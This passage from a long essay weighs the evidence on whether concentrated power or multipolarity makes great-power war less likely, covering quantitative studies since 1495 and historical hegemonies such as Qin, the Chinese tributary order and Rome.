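The number of great powers cannot fully explain why wars between them became rarer. Europe was multipolar throughout the centuries in which these wars were declining, and the peace that began under two superpowers continued after one collapsed. Levy reports that many critics think the distribution of power explains too little of the variation between war and peace.

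Jervis (2002), in *Theories of War in an Era of Leading-Power Peace*, lists the main explanations for peace among the United States, Western Europe and Japan: changed ideas, democracy, economic interest, nuclear weapons and American hegemony. His own explanation combines the destructiveness of war, the gains from peace and the values these countries share. It doesn't cover Russia or China, whose relations with the United States carry most of the risk of a catastrophic war.

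**Nuclear weapons** do apply to those relations. In the first bargaining example, raise the cost of war from 10 to 200 for each side. A would then expect to lose 140 by fighting, so it would do better to give up the whole territory. John Owen, in a 2011 essay for Cato Unbound, limits the claim that nuclear weapons prevent war to pairs of states that could each retaliate after a surprise attack. Nuclear weapons did not prevent attacks on Israel or keep the superpowers out of Vietnam and Afghanistan. Huth and colleagues found that nuclear weapons had no systematic effect on how often great powers started disputes. This is compatible with Owen's claim, because states can start disputes as often as before and still avoid war.

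If nuclear weapons explain the peace, it is less reassuring for humanity than it looks from the figures. The weapons make war less likely but would make it far worse, and the threat of greater destruction does nothing to prevent a war that starts by accident.

Democracy and trade could each help states bargain. A government that answers to voters may find it harder to break a public promise, which makes its commitments more believable. Trade gives both sides more to lose from war, yet European countries traded heavily with each other before 1914 and still went to war.

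**Aversion to war** is the explanation that John Mueller prefers. In *["Pax Americana" Is a Myth](#)*

Mueller (2020) points out that before the First World War, serious writers in Europe and North America routinely praised war as noble, cleansing and progressive, and called peace corrupt and degrading. After 1918 almost nobody did. Mueller isn't sure why this war changed minds when earlier ones had not, but notes that it was the first to follow a substantial organized campaign against war.

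On this view, the United States was not essential to the peace that followed 1945. The Germans and Japanese had turned against the militarists who had ruined them. The Soviet Union preferred subversion to invasion, and historians who searched its archives found no serious plans for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe. Mueller also regards trade, democracy and international institutions mostly as results of peace, whereas the usual argument treats them as causes.

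The Second World War is the obvious objection, since it began only 21 years after the supposed change of heart. Mueller answers that Japan had barely taken part in the First World War and had not learned its lesson, and that in Europe only Hitler wanted another great war. If so, general aversion to war is a weak protection, because one leader was enough to start a war despite it.

This answer also makes the number of powers matter again. Suppose each great power has a 5 percent chance per generation of producing such a leader (the figure is invented). The chance that at least one such leader emerges is then 5 percent with one great power and about 23 percent ($1 - 0.95^5$) with five. A sole great power would be less likely than five to produce such a leader, but if it did, nobody would be strong enough to stop that leader.

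Mueller wrote before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and thought fears of an assertive Russia were exaggerated. The invasion shows that aversion to war does not restrain every major government, although it has not led to a war between great powers.

### Did American power sustain the other causes?

Christopher Fettweis (2017) examined the theory and evidence behind the claim that American hegemony produced the recent decline in armed conflict, and found them "rather thin". He concluded that unipolarity and peace probably coincided by chance, and that the peace should last long after unipolarity ends.

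Owen offers the best answer to this argument. He accepts that trade, economic growth and democracy may all promote peace, but finds it puzzling that so many helpful causes appeared at once. American hegemony might be the reason. Washington pressed other countries to open their markets from the 1940s on, and the Western victory in the Cold War discredited the communist alternative and ended Soviet support for governments and rebels in poor countries. The United States supported democracy less consistently, mainly where it did not expect voters to choose an anti-American government.

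If Owen is right, a study that controls for trade and democracy could wrongly conclude that American power had no effect, because that power worked through both. But Owen says he is suggesting this idea and has not tested it, and much of what he means by hegemony, such as persuasion and the appeal of ideas, is hard to measure. Mueller would reply that Western Europe was the main model for the new democracies to its east, and that Western European governments had drawn a reluctant United States into NATO.

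Fettweis expects trade, democracy and peace to survive a decline in American power, while Owen expects them to decay with it. Such a decline would help test the two views, but it would be a single case, with many other things changing at the same time.

### Forecasts from polarity alone

If this view is even partly right, knowing that the world will be multipolar is not enough to forecast war. A forecaster also needs to know how fast power is shifting, whether the strong powers are satisfied with what they have, what weapons they hold and who leads them. These factors could easily matter more than the number of powers.

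The past is also a poor guide to the yearly risk of a future multipolar world, because most multipolar history predates nuclear weapons. We can learn something from it about how often several powers drift into war, but much less about how often they would when each could destroy the others.

Even a forecaster who knew all these things could not predict particular wars. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a crisis ends in war is partly random. If leaders could tell that a demand would lead to war, they would usually change it, so the wars that happen tend to be the ones they could not foresee. An outside observer, who knows less than they do, can hardly do better. But a comparison of total risk over centuries needs only the rate of war, and we can know a rate without being able to predict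 each case, as we do with coin tosses.

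## What the statistical record since 1495 shows

Since the 1970s, political scientists have tried to determine whether the rate of war depends on how concentrated power is. Many used the same list of wars and the same figures for national strength but reached opposite conclusions.

### How to measure concentration

Most tests that start after 1815 use capability concentration, an index that Singer and his colleagues at the Correlates of War developed. It measures how far the great powers' shares of their combined strength spread around the average, and divides this by the widest spread possible for that number of powers. With $n$ great powers holding shares $s_i$,

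$$\text{CON}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i s_i^2-1/n}{1-1/n}}.$$

Suppose four powers hold 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent. Their squared shares add up to 0.34, and $1/n$ is 0.25, so the index is $\sqrt{0.09/0.75}$, or 0.35.

| Shares of four great powers (percent) | Description | CON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | All equal | 0 |
| 40, 40, 10, 10 | Two superpowers | 0.35 |
| 51, 17, 16, 16 | One leader | 0.35 |
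| 100, 0, 0, 0 | One power has everything | 1 |

A system with two superpowers can have the same score as one with a single leader, so a test that uses only this index can't show whether one dominant power is safer than two.

The score also depends on which states count as great powers. If the United States and the Soviet Union had been exactly equal and no other state counted, the Cold War would score 0, the same as a perfect balance among many powers. If they had each held 40 percent and three weaker powers had split the rest equally, it would score 0.41.

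In the Correlates of War data for 1816 to 2007, the strongest state's share of the great powers' combined strength ranged from about 24 to 60 percent, so no test based on these data covers anything close to a monopoly of power.

### Opposite answers for two centuries

Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey ran the first major test in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965* (1972). They measured the concentration of capabilities every five years and compared it with the nation-months of war that followed. A nation-month is one state at war for one month, so a ten-month war among three states adds 30.

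More concentrated power went with more war in the nineteenth century, as balance-of-power theory predicts, and with less war in the twentieth, as Organski's theory predicts. But dividing the data by century leaves only about 15 readings for each, and the two world wars dominate the twentieth-century readings. Power was unusually evenly spread around 1900 and again just before 1939, and very concentrated after 1945. The twentieth-century result is therefore largely a contrast between the world wars and the Cold War.

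Wayman used much the same data, for 1815 to 1965, to test his distinction between concentrated strength and tight alliance blocs. He called the system bipolar in strength when the top two powers held more than half of the great powers' capabilities. For alliances, he counted each bloc, and each great power outside a bloc, as one pole, then divided the number of poles by the number of great powers. A low ratio means tight blocs. If three of five great powers share a defense pact and the other two are unaligned, there are three poles and the ratio is 0.6.

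The two measures were almost uncorrelated (0.01 or 0.12, depending on the index of strength), so a test that mixes them may not measure either one.

Wayman found that power was spread out, or multipolar, 34 percent of the time, and that 27 percent of the great powers' wars began in those periods. The difference is too small to mean much. But three quarters of the wars that began under multipolarity were large, including both world wars, while three quarters of those that began under bipolarity were small. This pattern is somewhat weaker with other cutoffs for "large" and "bipolar".

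This may partly explain why Wayman disagreed with Singer's group about the nineteenth century. Singer's group measured the total amount of war, which depends on both how many wars start and how big they get, while this test of Wayman's measured only how big they get.

Wayman, however, uses "bipolar" in an unusual sense. By his cutoff, two thirds of the 31 readings were bipolar, but only five of the 31 came after 1945, so most of his bipolar years belong to a period that other scholars call multipolar. His finding is better evidence that unequal great powers fight smaller wars than that a world like the Cold War is safe.

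The results for alliances depended on the century. In the twentieth, a loosening of blocs was followed by a fall in war over the next five years (a correlation of −0.56). In the nineteenth, looser blocs were associated with more war. Wayman suspected that rising hostility had both caused war and led governments to leave their alliances and keep their options open, but he had no measure of hostility to test this. None of his correlations explained as much as half of the variation in war.

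### Five centuries and two kinds of power

Tests that go back to the 1490s include more changes in the distribution of power, though the records are poorer. *Polarity, the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare* (Thompson, 1986) covers 1494 to 1983. Thompson found that war between global powers was least common in years with one dominant or nearly dominant power, slightly more common with two, and much more common with several. In some periods, though, war was as common with two powers as with several.

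Levy (1985), in *The Polarity of the System and International Stability*, studied nearly the same centuries and found that unipolar periods were the least stable, which is close to the opposite conclusion about a single dominant power.

Levy and Thompson were looking at different dominant powers. Thompson follows long-cycle theory, which ranks states by their navies and global reach, so his leaders are states such as Britain. Levy counts a period as unipolar when one state was by far the strongest land power in Europe, as France was under Louis XIV and Napoleon. The same war could therefore count against unipolarity in Levy's test and against multipolarity in Thompson's.

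In his later review, Levy suggested that both theories might be right. Europe may have been safest when its armies were balanced, and the wider world safest when one state led in trade, finance and naval power. A rich naval power with a small army did not threaten to conquer its neighbors, so they had little reason to unite against it. Rasler and Thompson, whom Levy cites, argue that the most dangerous combination was a weakening global leader and a rising land power in Europe. This fits the wars of Louis XIV, the Napoleonic wars and both world wars.

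If this is correct, the effect of concentrated power depends on whether others fear that its holder will conquer them. The historical leaders with the best records could not have occupied the other great powers, so they are a poor model for an authority that could overpower everyone.

Exhaustion from war may also explain some of the peace that Thompson found under a single leader. In long-cycle theory, each leader emerges from a global war, so naval power is most concentrated just after such a war, when states are least able to start another. That exhaustion would wear off even if the leader stayed strong.

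Edward Spiezio (1990) tested Gilpin's theory on Britain alone, from 1815 to 1939, which avoided comparing different leading powers. He found that wars were less frequent when Britain's relative power was greater. But Britain's lead rose and fell only once in that period, and many other changes occurred as it declined, including the unification of Germany.

Cupitt, Whitlock and Whitlock (1993), in *British Hegemony and Militarized Interstate Disputes, 1815-1939*, tested rival explanations of the same era using militarized disputes short of war as well as wars. These disputes are much more common than wars, so researchers can estimate their rate more precisely. But the data still cover only one hegemon, Britain, so they don't allow a comparison with another.

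### A curve instead of a line

Most of these researchers looked for a straight-line relationship, in which war becomes steadily more or less common as power becomes more concentrated. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found a curve in which wars started most often at middling levels of concentration and less often when power was very equal or very unequal.

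To see why this matters, suppose that the expected number of wars in a decade is

$$W = 1 + 20C - 40C^2,$$

where $C$ is the concentration index and the coefficients are invented. There are 2.6 wars a decade when $C$ is 0.1, 3.5 when it is 0.25, and 2.6 again when it is 0.4. A researcher whose data ran from 0.1 to 0.25 would conclude that concentration causes war. One with data from 0.25 to 0.4 would conclude that it prevents war.

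A curve, with war most likely when power is neither very equal nor dominated by one state, could also explain why believers in balance and in dominance can both find supporting cases. An attacker has little hope of an easy win when power is very equal, and nobody can challenge a state that is far ahead. In between, a strong state may think it can win and the others may think they can still resist.

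Mansfield also found that the number of great powers and the inequality among them both matter, and that the effect of each depends on the other. So whether five powers are safer than three may depend on how equal they are.

Mansfield found fewer wars when power was very equal, although power was fairly equal before both world wars. Both can be true because Mansfield counted how often wars began, so each world war counts no more than a small one. The same conditions could produce few wars and still produce the worst ones. Mansfield's curve is therefore less informative about existential risk than a similar curve for severity would be.

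War becomes rarer as concentration rises past the middle, but the data do not show whether this trend would continue to a singleton, where concentration would be near 1. Even at the highest values in the data, the other great powers had armies.

### Longer wars, and whether the powers cooperate

Polarity may affect how long wars last as well as how often they start. *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited* compares five measures of polarity with the length of wars from 1816 to 1992 and finds initial support for the idea that wars last longer when there are more poles. It uses a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an ongoing war will end in the next period. For example, a war with a 5 percent chance of ending each month would last 20 months on average. If extra poles reduced that chance to 4 percent, the average would rise to 25 months.

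That is a point in favor of concentrated power, but a war can be long without being very deadly. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* attributes the largest wars between states to escalation, in which the fighting intensifies as the war goes on. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, while wars between states can keep growing. This is mildly encouraging about a world state, where every war would be a civil war. But past civil wars took place inside single countries, and a rebellion against a world government could be much bigger.

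Some researchers have asked whether concentration works only when the great powers also cooperate. They gave each year from 1816 to 2007 a score for cooperation:

- 1 point if nearly all the great powers belonged to an active security institution or took part in a congress, such as the ones that followed the Napoleonic wars
- 1 point if nearly all of them shared an alliance that was not aimed at another great power
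- minus 1.5 points if some of them had joined together against another

The years 1816 to 1822 score 2, the most hostile part of the Cold War scores −1.5, and the years after 1995 score 0.5. The study concluded that a more peaceful world requires both concentrated power and cooperation among the strongest states. This agrees with Wohlforth's later view that American strength alone could not explain the peace after 1991.

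It is hard to tell how much of this effect is causal. Governments form hostile alliances when they expect trouble, so a low score may be an early sign of a coming war rather than a cause of it. The cooperation also took place among several powers that could each have refused, so it is not obvious what the equivalent would be under a guardian.

Recent tests have mostly been narrower. For example, Motin studied three-power systems, and Hägerdal and colleagues studied American interventions.

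### Why the results conflict

Mansfield (1988), in *The Distribution of Wars over Time*, compared several lists of wars and found that they agreed poorly with one another. Yet many central tests, including those of the link between hegemony and war, gave much the same result whichever list he used, so the choice of list is probably not the main reason studies disagree.

A bigger problem is that the measures of polarity are inconsistent with each other. Wayman compared eight published measures of alliance blocs with his own and found that some pairs were unrelated or even moved in opposite directions. The 1950s had the tightest blocs of any decade since Napoleon by his measure, but were among the four most multipolar decades by one of Bueno de Mesquita's.

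Bueno de Mesquita counted groups among all states, including minor ones. In 1960 one of his eleven groups consisted of Finland and Mongolia. Eleven groups make 55 pairs, and each group belongs to ten of them, so these two countries added as many pairs as NATO did. Wayman reasonably doubted that they affected the risk of a great war as much as NATO did.

*A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* (2009), a dissertation from the University of Alabama, applied the same test to rival classifications of polarity by Mearsheimer, Levy, Modelski and others. It examined conflict between pairs of states, controlling for democracy, trade and international organizations, and found that unipolarity was the most peaceful, followed by bipolarity and then multipolarity.

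A common design makes the classifications easier to compare, but it does not add new cases of polarity. Thousands of pairs of states in the same year all share the same polarity, so adding pairs only makes a study look larger. By the usual count, polarity has changed just twice since 1495, around 1945 and around 1990. The three resulting periods can be ranked in six ways, so a theory that predicts the exact order has a one in six chance of being right by luck.

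Levy's and Thompson's classifications contain more changes, which is their main advantage. But the extra changes come from choosing whether to count navies or armies, and their results show that this choice can reverse the answer.

### Trends that have nothing to do with polarity

Many other possible causes of peace also changed over these centuries, including nuclear weapons, trade, democracy and, easily overlooked, the number of states. In *The Frequency of Wars*, Harrison and Wolf (2011) counted the pairs of countries in a military dispute each year, including disputes in which they only displayed force. That count grew by about 2 percent a year from 1870 to 2001, which would make it about thirteen times larger by the end.

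Meanwhile, the number of countries rose from fewer than 50 to more than 180 as empires broke up, so the number of possible pairs of countries rose from about 1,000 to more than 17,000. Conflict per pair was therefore lower at the end of the period than in the 1870s, although total conflict was much higher.

Harrison and Wolf think the total still matters because everyone shares one planet. They also point out that the number of countries is linked to war, since new states often begin in war or soon fight one. The total is probably the better figure for existential risk, although most of these disputes were far too small to threaten humanity. The number of possible pairs of countries rose as the world moved from many great powers to one, so dividing the total by pairs may make the later systems look safer.

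Their data also help test the claim that unipolarity made the United States unusually warlike. Between 1870 and 1945, the United States accounted for 9.3 percent of the years that pairs of countries spent in conflict. Its share rose to 11.2 percent during the Cold War and fell to 10.8 percent in the decade that ended in 2001. By this measure, the United States did not become more warlike relative to other countries in the first decade of unipolarity. However, the figures leave out most of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and a display of force counts as much as an invasion.

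### A few wars account for most of the deaths

The two world wars account for roughly four fifths of the battle deaths in the Correlates of War list of wars between states. Any test of severity therefore depends mostly on what the world was like in 1914 and 1939. The world was multipolar in both years by the usual count, and this is a large part of the case against multipolarity.

The fact that both wars fell in multipolar years is weaker evidence than it may seem. The world was multipolar for 130 of the 196 years from 1816 to 2011. Even if polarity had no effect and the wars were independent of each other, there would have been about a 44 percent chance of both falling in multipolar years. In fact they were not independent, since the second grew partly out of the first.

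In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested two claims about war by Lewis Fry Richardson, whose model of arms races influenced Deutsch and Singer. Richardson thought that wars begin at random at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a *power law*, a distribution in which enormous events are rare, but much less rare than they would be if war sizes varied the way human heights do. Clauset explained the results again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*.

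Clauset found that both claims fit the wars from 1823 to 2003. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the chance that a war kills at least $x$ people is roughly

$$P(X \ge x) = \left(\frac{x}{7061}\right)^{-0.53}.$$

By this formula, a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. Clauset explains that if human heights followed a power law with the same average as now, most Americans would be 17 centimeters tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people one by one could go a long time without meeting a giant and wrongly conclude that giants had disappeared.

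Averages are unreliable for the same reason. With an exponent this low, the theoretical average war size is infinite, so the average in the data never settles as more wars are added, and one new war can be larger than all the earlier ones combined.

In Clauset's model, wars at least as deadly as the Second World War happen about once every 161 years, with a 43 percent chance of at least one in any century. If the formula held at larger sizes, a war ten times as deadly would happen about every 550 years. But the formula is based on wars fought almost entirely with conventional weapons, and nobody can check it so far beyond the data. Nuclear weapons could make such a war more or less likely than this estimate.

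### How long the peace would have to last

By Clauset's threshold, there were 19 large wars in the 117 years before 1940 and 5 in the next 64. To test whether chance could explain the drop, he kept the dates of all 95 wars and repeatedly drew their sizes at random from the historical record. In 62 percent of these simulated histories, some stretch of 64 years or more was at least as quiet as the real period that began in 1940. A period as violent as 1914 to 1939, which had ten large wars, appeared in 11 percent.

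The 62 percent figure depends on letting the quiet stretch occur anywhere in the record. If we had decided in advance to compare the years before and after 1940, the quiet would look more unusual. With a constant rate of large wars, five or fewer of the 24 would fall in the last 64 years only about 10 percent of the time. But scholars became interested in 1940 because they already knew what had happened before and after it, and that date also puts the Second World War just inside the violent period. The fairest figure is probably between 10 and 62 percent.

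Clauset then estimated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 to become statistically distinguishable from luck. Even if there were no more large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has already ruled out that possibility.

His test could easily miss a moderate improvement because there were so few large wars, and he writes that the data rule out only a dramatic one. Peace among the European powers may have coincided with more war in the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, which would leave the world total about the same. He finds it puzzling that the total stayed so steady while the number of states, the population and the technology of war all changed enormously.

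According to Science 2.0's *The Long Peace*, two statisticians at the University of Oslo date the start of the more peaceful period to the Vietnam War instead of 1945. The later date puts the Korean War and much of the Vietnam War in the violent period, so the years that follow look more peaceful. But a researcher who tries many possible dates is more likely to find a break by chance.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a conclusion similar to Clauset's with a simpler calculation. The Mershon Center's *An End to War* explains that he counted about two systemic wars, those that engulf the whole international system, per century over the past five centuries. That is a risk of about 2 percent a year, so the probability of going $T$ years without one is $0.98^T$. This is still 24 percent after 70 years and falls below 5 percent, the usual standard for ruling out chance, only after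 about 150 years. Going 81 years without a systemic war, as the world did from 1945 to 2026, would happen by luck about one time in five.

More generally, if a disaster has a small chance $p$ of happening each year, it takes about $3/p$ quiet years to show at the same standard that the risk has fallen:

| Yearly risk to rule out | Comparable event | Quiet years needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percent | A systemic war, by Braumoeller's count | 150 |
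| 0.6 percent | A war as deadly as the Second World War, by Clauset's model | About 480 |
| 0.1 percent | The invented yearly catastrophe from the start of this comparison | 3,000 |

Under any system, peaceful years are therefore weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that would be rare anyway. We cannot conclude from eighty years without a great war that a world of several nuclear powers is safe enough for the next thousand years, or from thirty years of American dominance that a world with one leader is.

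Braumoeller also objected to measuring the decline of war by deaths per person, one of the measures Wohlforth relied on. If the population doubles and the same number of people die in war, the rate falls by half, even though states are just as willing to fight. Clauset makes a similar criticism. The rate does, however, measure how likely an individual is to die in a war.

Braumoeller preferred to divide the number of times states use force by the number of pairs of states with a plausible reason to fight, which excludes pairs such as Bolivia and Botswana. He found essentially no change in this rate over 200 years.

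*Only the Dead* (Braumoeller, 2019) also examines international orders, which are groups of states that share rules and often a leader. *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (Reiter, 2020) summarizes the result as mixed, in that an order may reduce conflict among its members while increasing conflict between members and outsiders. This could reconcile some of the evidence for and against hegemony, because a leader might pacify its allies while fighting those who reject its rules. A worldwide order would have no outsiders, but these data cannot show whether the conflict would disappear or turn into rebellion.

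Reiter was more hopeful than Braumoeller. He agreed that war had not declined during the Cold War, and his own team had found several wars missing from the Correlates of War list. But he pointed out in 2020 that there had been no clear war between states since 2003, except arguably the fighting between Russia and Ukraine, and he thought the tools for preventing war might be improving. The period without a clear war between states ended in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

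### Peace between great powers may be different

Clauset counted large wars among all states, but the evidence for change is stronger for wars with great powers on both sides. *The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward 2002) lists ten of these since 1816, the last of them in Korea. It also cites Levy's earlier estimate that, based on the previous five centuries, the chance of no great-power war from 1945 to 1989 was 0.5 percent.

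Siverson and Ward thought this made the peace look more exceptional than it was. If China counts as a great power, the Korean War was a great-power war, and the peace began in 1953. There were also fewer great powers after 1945, so fewer pairs could fight. An average year had about 20 pairs from 1871 to 1913 and about 12 from 1947 to 2000. By that standard, the peace from 1871 to 1913 was more surprising. They also counted 881 windows of 42 years in which two great powers stayed at peace, including windows that overlap, and concluded that such a stretch is not especially rare for any one pair.

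But peace between one pair of powers is much easier to keep than peace among all pairs at once. Britain and France could go 125 years without fighting each other while each fought other countries. Levy's calculation came closer to measuring whether any of the powers go to war, which is what matters for a world of many powers.

The peace has also lasted much longer since they wrote. There were ten such wars from 1816 to 1953, or about one every 14 years. If they began at random at that rate, the chance of none from 1953 to 2026 would be about 0.5 percent. The real figure should be higher because these wars came in clusters, which leave longer gaps between them. Four began between 1853 and 1870, for example, and three in 1938 and 1939.

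Even so, this is better evidence of a real change than anything in the data on large wars generally. It is not evidence for a particular polarity, because the peace began with two superpowers and continued with one. It is also much weaker evidence about how many people would die in a war between great powers than about how often such wars happen.

### The tests compared

| Test | Period | Measure of power | Measure of war | Verdict |
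| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singer, Bremer and Stuckey | 1820–1965 | Concentration index | Nation-months of war | Concentration went with more war in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth |
| Wayman | 1815–1965 | Share of the top two powers; alliance blocs | Size and amount of war | Smaller wars when two powers held most of the strength; tight blocs went with more war only in the twentieth century |
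| Levy | 1495–1975 | Dominance in Europe | Great-power wars | One dominant power was the least stable arrangement |
| Thompson | 1494–1983 | Global and naval power | War between global powers | One dominant power was safest and several were most dangerous |
| Spiezio | 1815–1939 | Britain's relative power | Frequency of war | Fewer wars when Britain was stronger |
| Mansfield | Nineteenth and twentieth centuries | Concentration index | Frequency of war | Most wars at middling concentration |
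| *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited* | 1816–1992 | Five measures of polarity | Length of wars | Longer wars with more poles |
| Concentration combined with cooperation | 1816–2007 | Concentration index and cooperation score | Conflict between states | Peace needs both |
| Clauset | 1823–2003 | None; compares periods | Large wars | No detectable change after 1945 |
| Braumoeller | Past five centuries; 1816 onward | None; looks for trends | Systemic wars; uses of force | No clear decline |

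## What empires and tributary orders show about durability and collapse

Political scientists built balance-of-power theory mainly on modern European history, where every attempt to dominate the continent failed. That history therefore offers little evidence about what happens when such an attempt succeeds. Single powers often came to dominate older and more distant systems, and their history shows how much peace they brought and how their rule ended.

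### How often one power has won

*Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) compared eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency toward balance. The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), reports that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance."

| System | Period | What happened |
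| --- | --- | --- |
| Assyria and its neighbors | 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated the Near East, then fell to the Babylonians and Medes |
| Greek cities and Persia | Fifth century BC | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| The Mediterranean (two studies) | Around 200 BC and after | Rome overcame all its rivals |
| India | About 600–232 BC | The Maurya Empire took most of the subcontinent |
| China | Up to 221 BC | The state of Qin conquered all the others |
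| The Americas | 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas built regional empires, which Spain conquered |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China led for centuries, until Western powers and Japan broke its position |

Two of the eight studies are about Rome, so the eight cover only seven systems, and the Greek and Roman systems overlap. The standard for hegemony is also fairly loose, since Kaufman and colleagues count a system as mainly hierarchical if one state dominates most of it. None of these powers, including Rome, was a singleton.

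The Chinese case shows how balancing can fail. In the fourth century BC, Qin began to register its population, give peasants land in return for taxes and military service, and govern conquered districts through appointed officials. Its rivals formed several alliances against it, but Qin broke them up with separate deals and bribes. Qi, the easternmost state, stood aside while Qin conquered the other five, and in 221 BC Qin took Qi as well.

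Besides buck-passing, Kaufman and colleagues list several reasons why states may fail to stop a rising power. Governments may not know which power is the real threat, and weakening one may help another. The reforms they need to catch up also hurt powerful people at home, who resist them.

The 2007 article found that lasting hegemony was most likely when the leader could govern what it conquered and no new powers entered the system from outside. To see why governing conquests matters, suppose a leader has a strength of 30 and five rivals have 14 each. If the leader can use 80 percent of the strength it captures, two conquests bring it to about 52, against 42 for the remaining three rivals combined. If holding conquered land uses up all the strength it yields, the leader is still at 30 and the other three can still stop it.

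The second condition helps explain why Europe was different. The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that new powers from Europe's edges, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly saved the European balance. No new powers can enter from outside a system that already covers the whole Earth.

*The End of Balance-of-Power Theory* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2009) challenged the 2007 article. The dispute depends largely on how soon the theory predicts a new balance will form, which Waltz never said. A defender can therefore point out that a coalition did eventually destroy Assyria. But the theory predicts very little if it allows a delay as long as Rome's dominance of the Mediterranean, which lasted six hundred years from the 160s BC, according to the blogger ahorbinski's summary of Arthur Eckstein's book on Rome's rise.

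The choice of cases is another possible weakness, because empires leave more records than failed attempts at empire, which would make hegemony look more common than it was. Still, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and concluded that balance is not the normal condition of international politics. In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory* (2009), he explained that a weaker theory might survive, one that keeps Waltz's account of the pressures on states but drops Waltz's prediction about the result.

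A leader's victory also changes the other states' incentives. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023) explains that Rome's neighbors in Italy had good reason to oppose it while they could still hope to contain it. Once they had failed, their best hope of keeping some autonomy was to support Rome. If a hegemon suffers a setback, these incentives reverse just as quickly, so an empire that relies on many vassal states can decline for a long time and then collapse suddenly. Assyria was near its greatest extent around 640 BC, and its enemies destroyed its capital, Nineveh, in 612.

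### Peace in the Chinese tributary order

The political scientist David Kang, who wrote the East Asian case study, is the main defender of the idea that hierarchy kept the peace there. In *East Asia Before the West* (2010), he counted only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841, a far better record than Europe's. China invaded Vietnam in the early fifteenth century, and Japan invaded Korea in the 1590s.

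Korean and Vietnamese rulers sent missions with tribute to the Chinese emperor and acknowledged his higher rank. In return, he formally recognized them and usually left them to govern as they liked. The missions also brought trade, and China sometimes protected these states, as when it sent armies to help Korea against Japan. Kang explains this order by a combination of China's great strength, commercial interests, Chinese identity and the acceptance of hierarchy. Everyone knew who ranked first, which fits Wohlforth's argument that a clear order of status prevents wars.

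The count depends heavily on which wars and states it includes. The Manchus invaded Korea in 1627 and 1636, and China invaded Vietnam again in 1788. Adding these makes five wars, or one every 95 years. Kang could reply that the Manchus did not yet rule China when they attacked Korea. But his four countries also leave out Champa, in what is now southern Vietnam. Champa sent tribute to China too, yet Vietnam still captured its capital in 1471 and annexed most of its land.

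Other critics point to wars on China's frontier. Alastair Iain Johnston, in *Cultural Realism* (1995), counted an average of about 1.1 external wars a year under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644). Yuan-kang Wang, in *Harmony and War* (2011), argued that Chinese rulers attacked when they were strong and became conciliatory when they were weak, regardless of what Confucian teaching said about force. In the 1750s the Qing dynasty destroyed the Zunghar state in Central Asia. Most of its perhaps 600,000 people were massacred, died of smallpox, or fled.

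Much of this evidence is compatible with Kang's claim, because he limits it to states that shared Chinese ideas about rank and government. His later work with Chinese and Korean records places most of the fighting on the northern and western frontiers. Both sides roughly agree that China had peaceful relations with neighbors who accepted its primacy and fought many of those who did not. Braumoeller found something similar for international orders since 1816.

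It is harder to say whether hierarchy caused the peace. Japan was across the sea and spent much of the period in civil war or near isolation. Vietnam drove out a Chinese occupation in 1427, and China may have left it alone afterward because conquest had failed. Kang's evidence also comes from one region with one leading country, so for most purposes it is a single case.

### Peace inside the Roman Empire

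Rome ended wars between Mediterranean states by absorbing the states, but Roman generals fought one another in civil wars until Augustus defeated his last rival in 30 BC. The next two centuries were the calmest in the region's ancient history.

The historian Ian Morris uses Rome and other ancient empires to argue for the benefits of large states. In *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014), he estimates that these empires reduced the share of people who died violently to roughly 2 to 5 percent, and that the share rose to 5 to 10 percent after they broke up. If he is right, hierarchy saved many lives even after we count conquest and oppression. But nobody kept such statistics at the time, so his ranges are educated guesses.

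Even the calm centuries included destructive revolts. The Roman historian Cassius Dio wrote that 580,000 people died in the fighting when Rome crushed the Jewish revolt of 132–135, and that famine and disease killed many more. Ancient writers often exaggerated, but if his figure is right, the fighting killed about 1 percent of an empire of some 60 million people.

The throne was another source of war. In 2019 the engineer Joseph Saleh applied the statistics of machine failure to Roman emperors and found that 43 of the 69 who ruled before the empire's final division in 395 died violently. Between 235 and 284 the empire had more than twenty emperors, and soldiers or rivals killed most of them. Ambitious generals across the whole Mediterranean had a reason to fight for the same office, whereas a disputed succession in a world of several states usually affects only one of them.

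| Kind of violence | Chinese order, 1368–1841 | Roman Empire, 27 BC–AD 395 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War between member states | Two wars among four countries, by Kang's count | Almost none, because Rome had absorbed the states |
| War at the frontier | Frequent wars with the Mongols; destruction of the Zunghars | Conquest of Britain and Dacia; repeated wars with Parthia and Persia |
| War inside the leading state | The fall of the Ming, which may have killed 25 million people | Jewish revolts; civil wars in 69, 193–197 and 235–284 |
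| Killing by rulers | Purges by the first Ming emperor, with some 45,000 dead by traditional figures | Massacres at Alexandria in 215 and Thessalonica in 390 |

Many of these figures are very uncertain, especially the one for the fall of the Ming, which depends on poor population records. But even if that figure is several times too high, internal war was far deadlier than the two wars in Kang's count. Counting only wars between states would miss most of the deaths in both orders.

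### How long empires last

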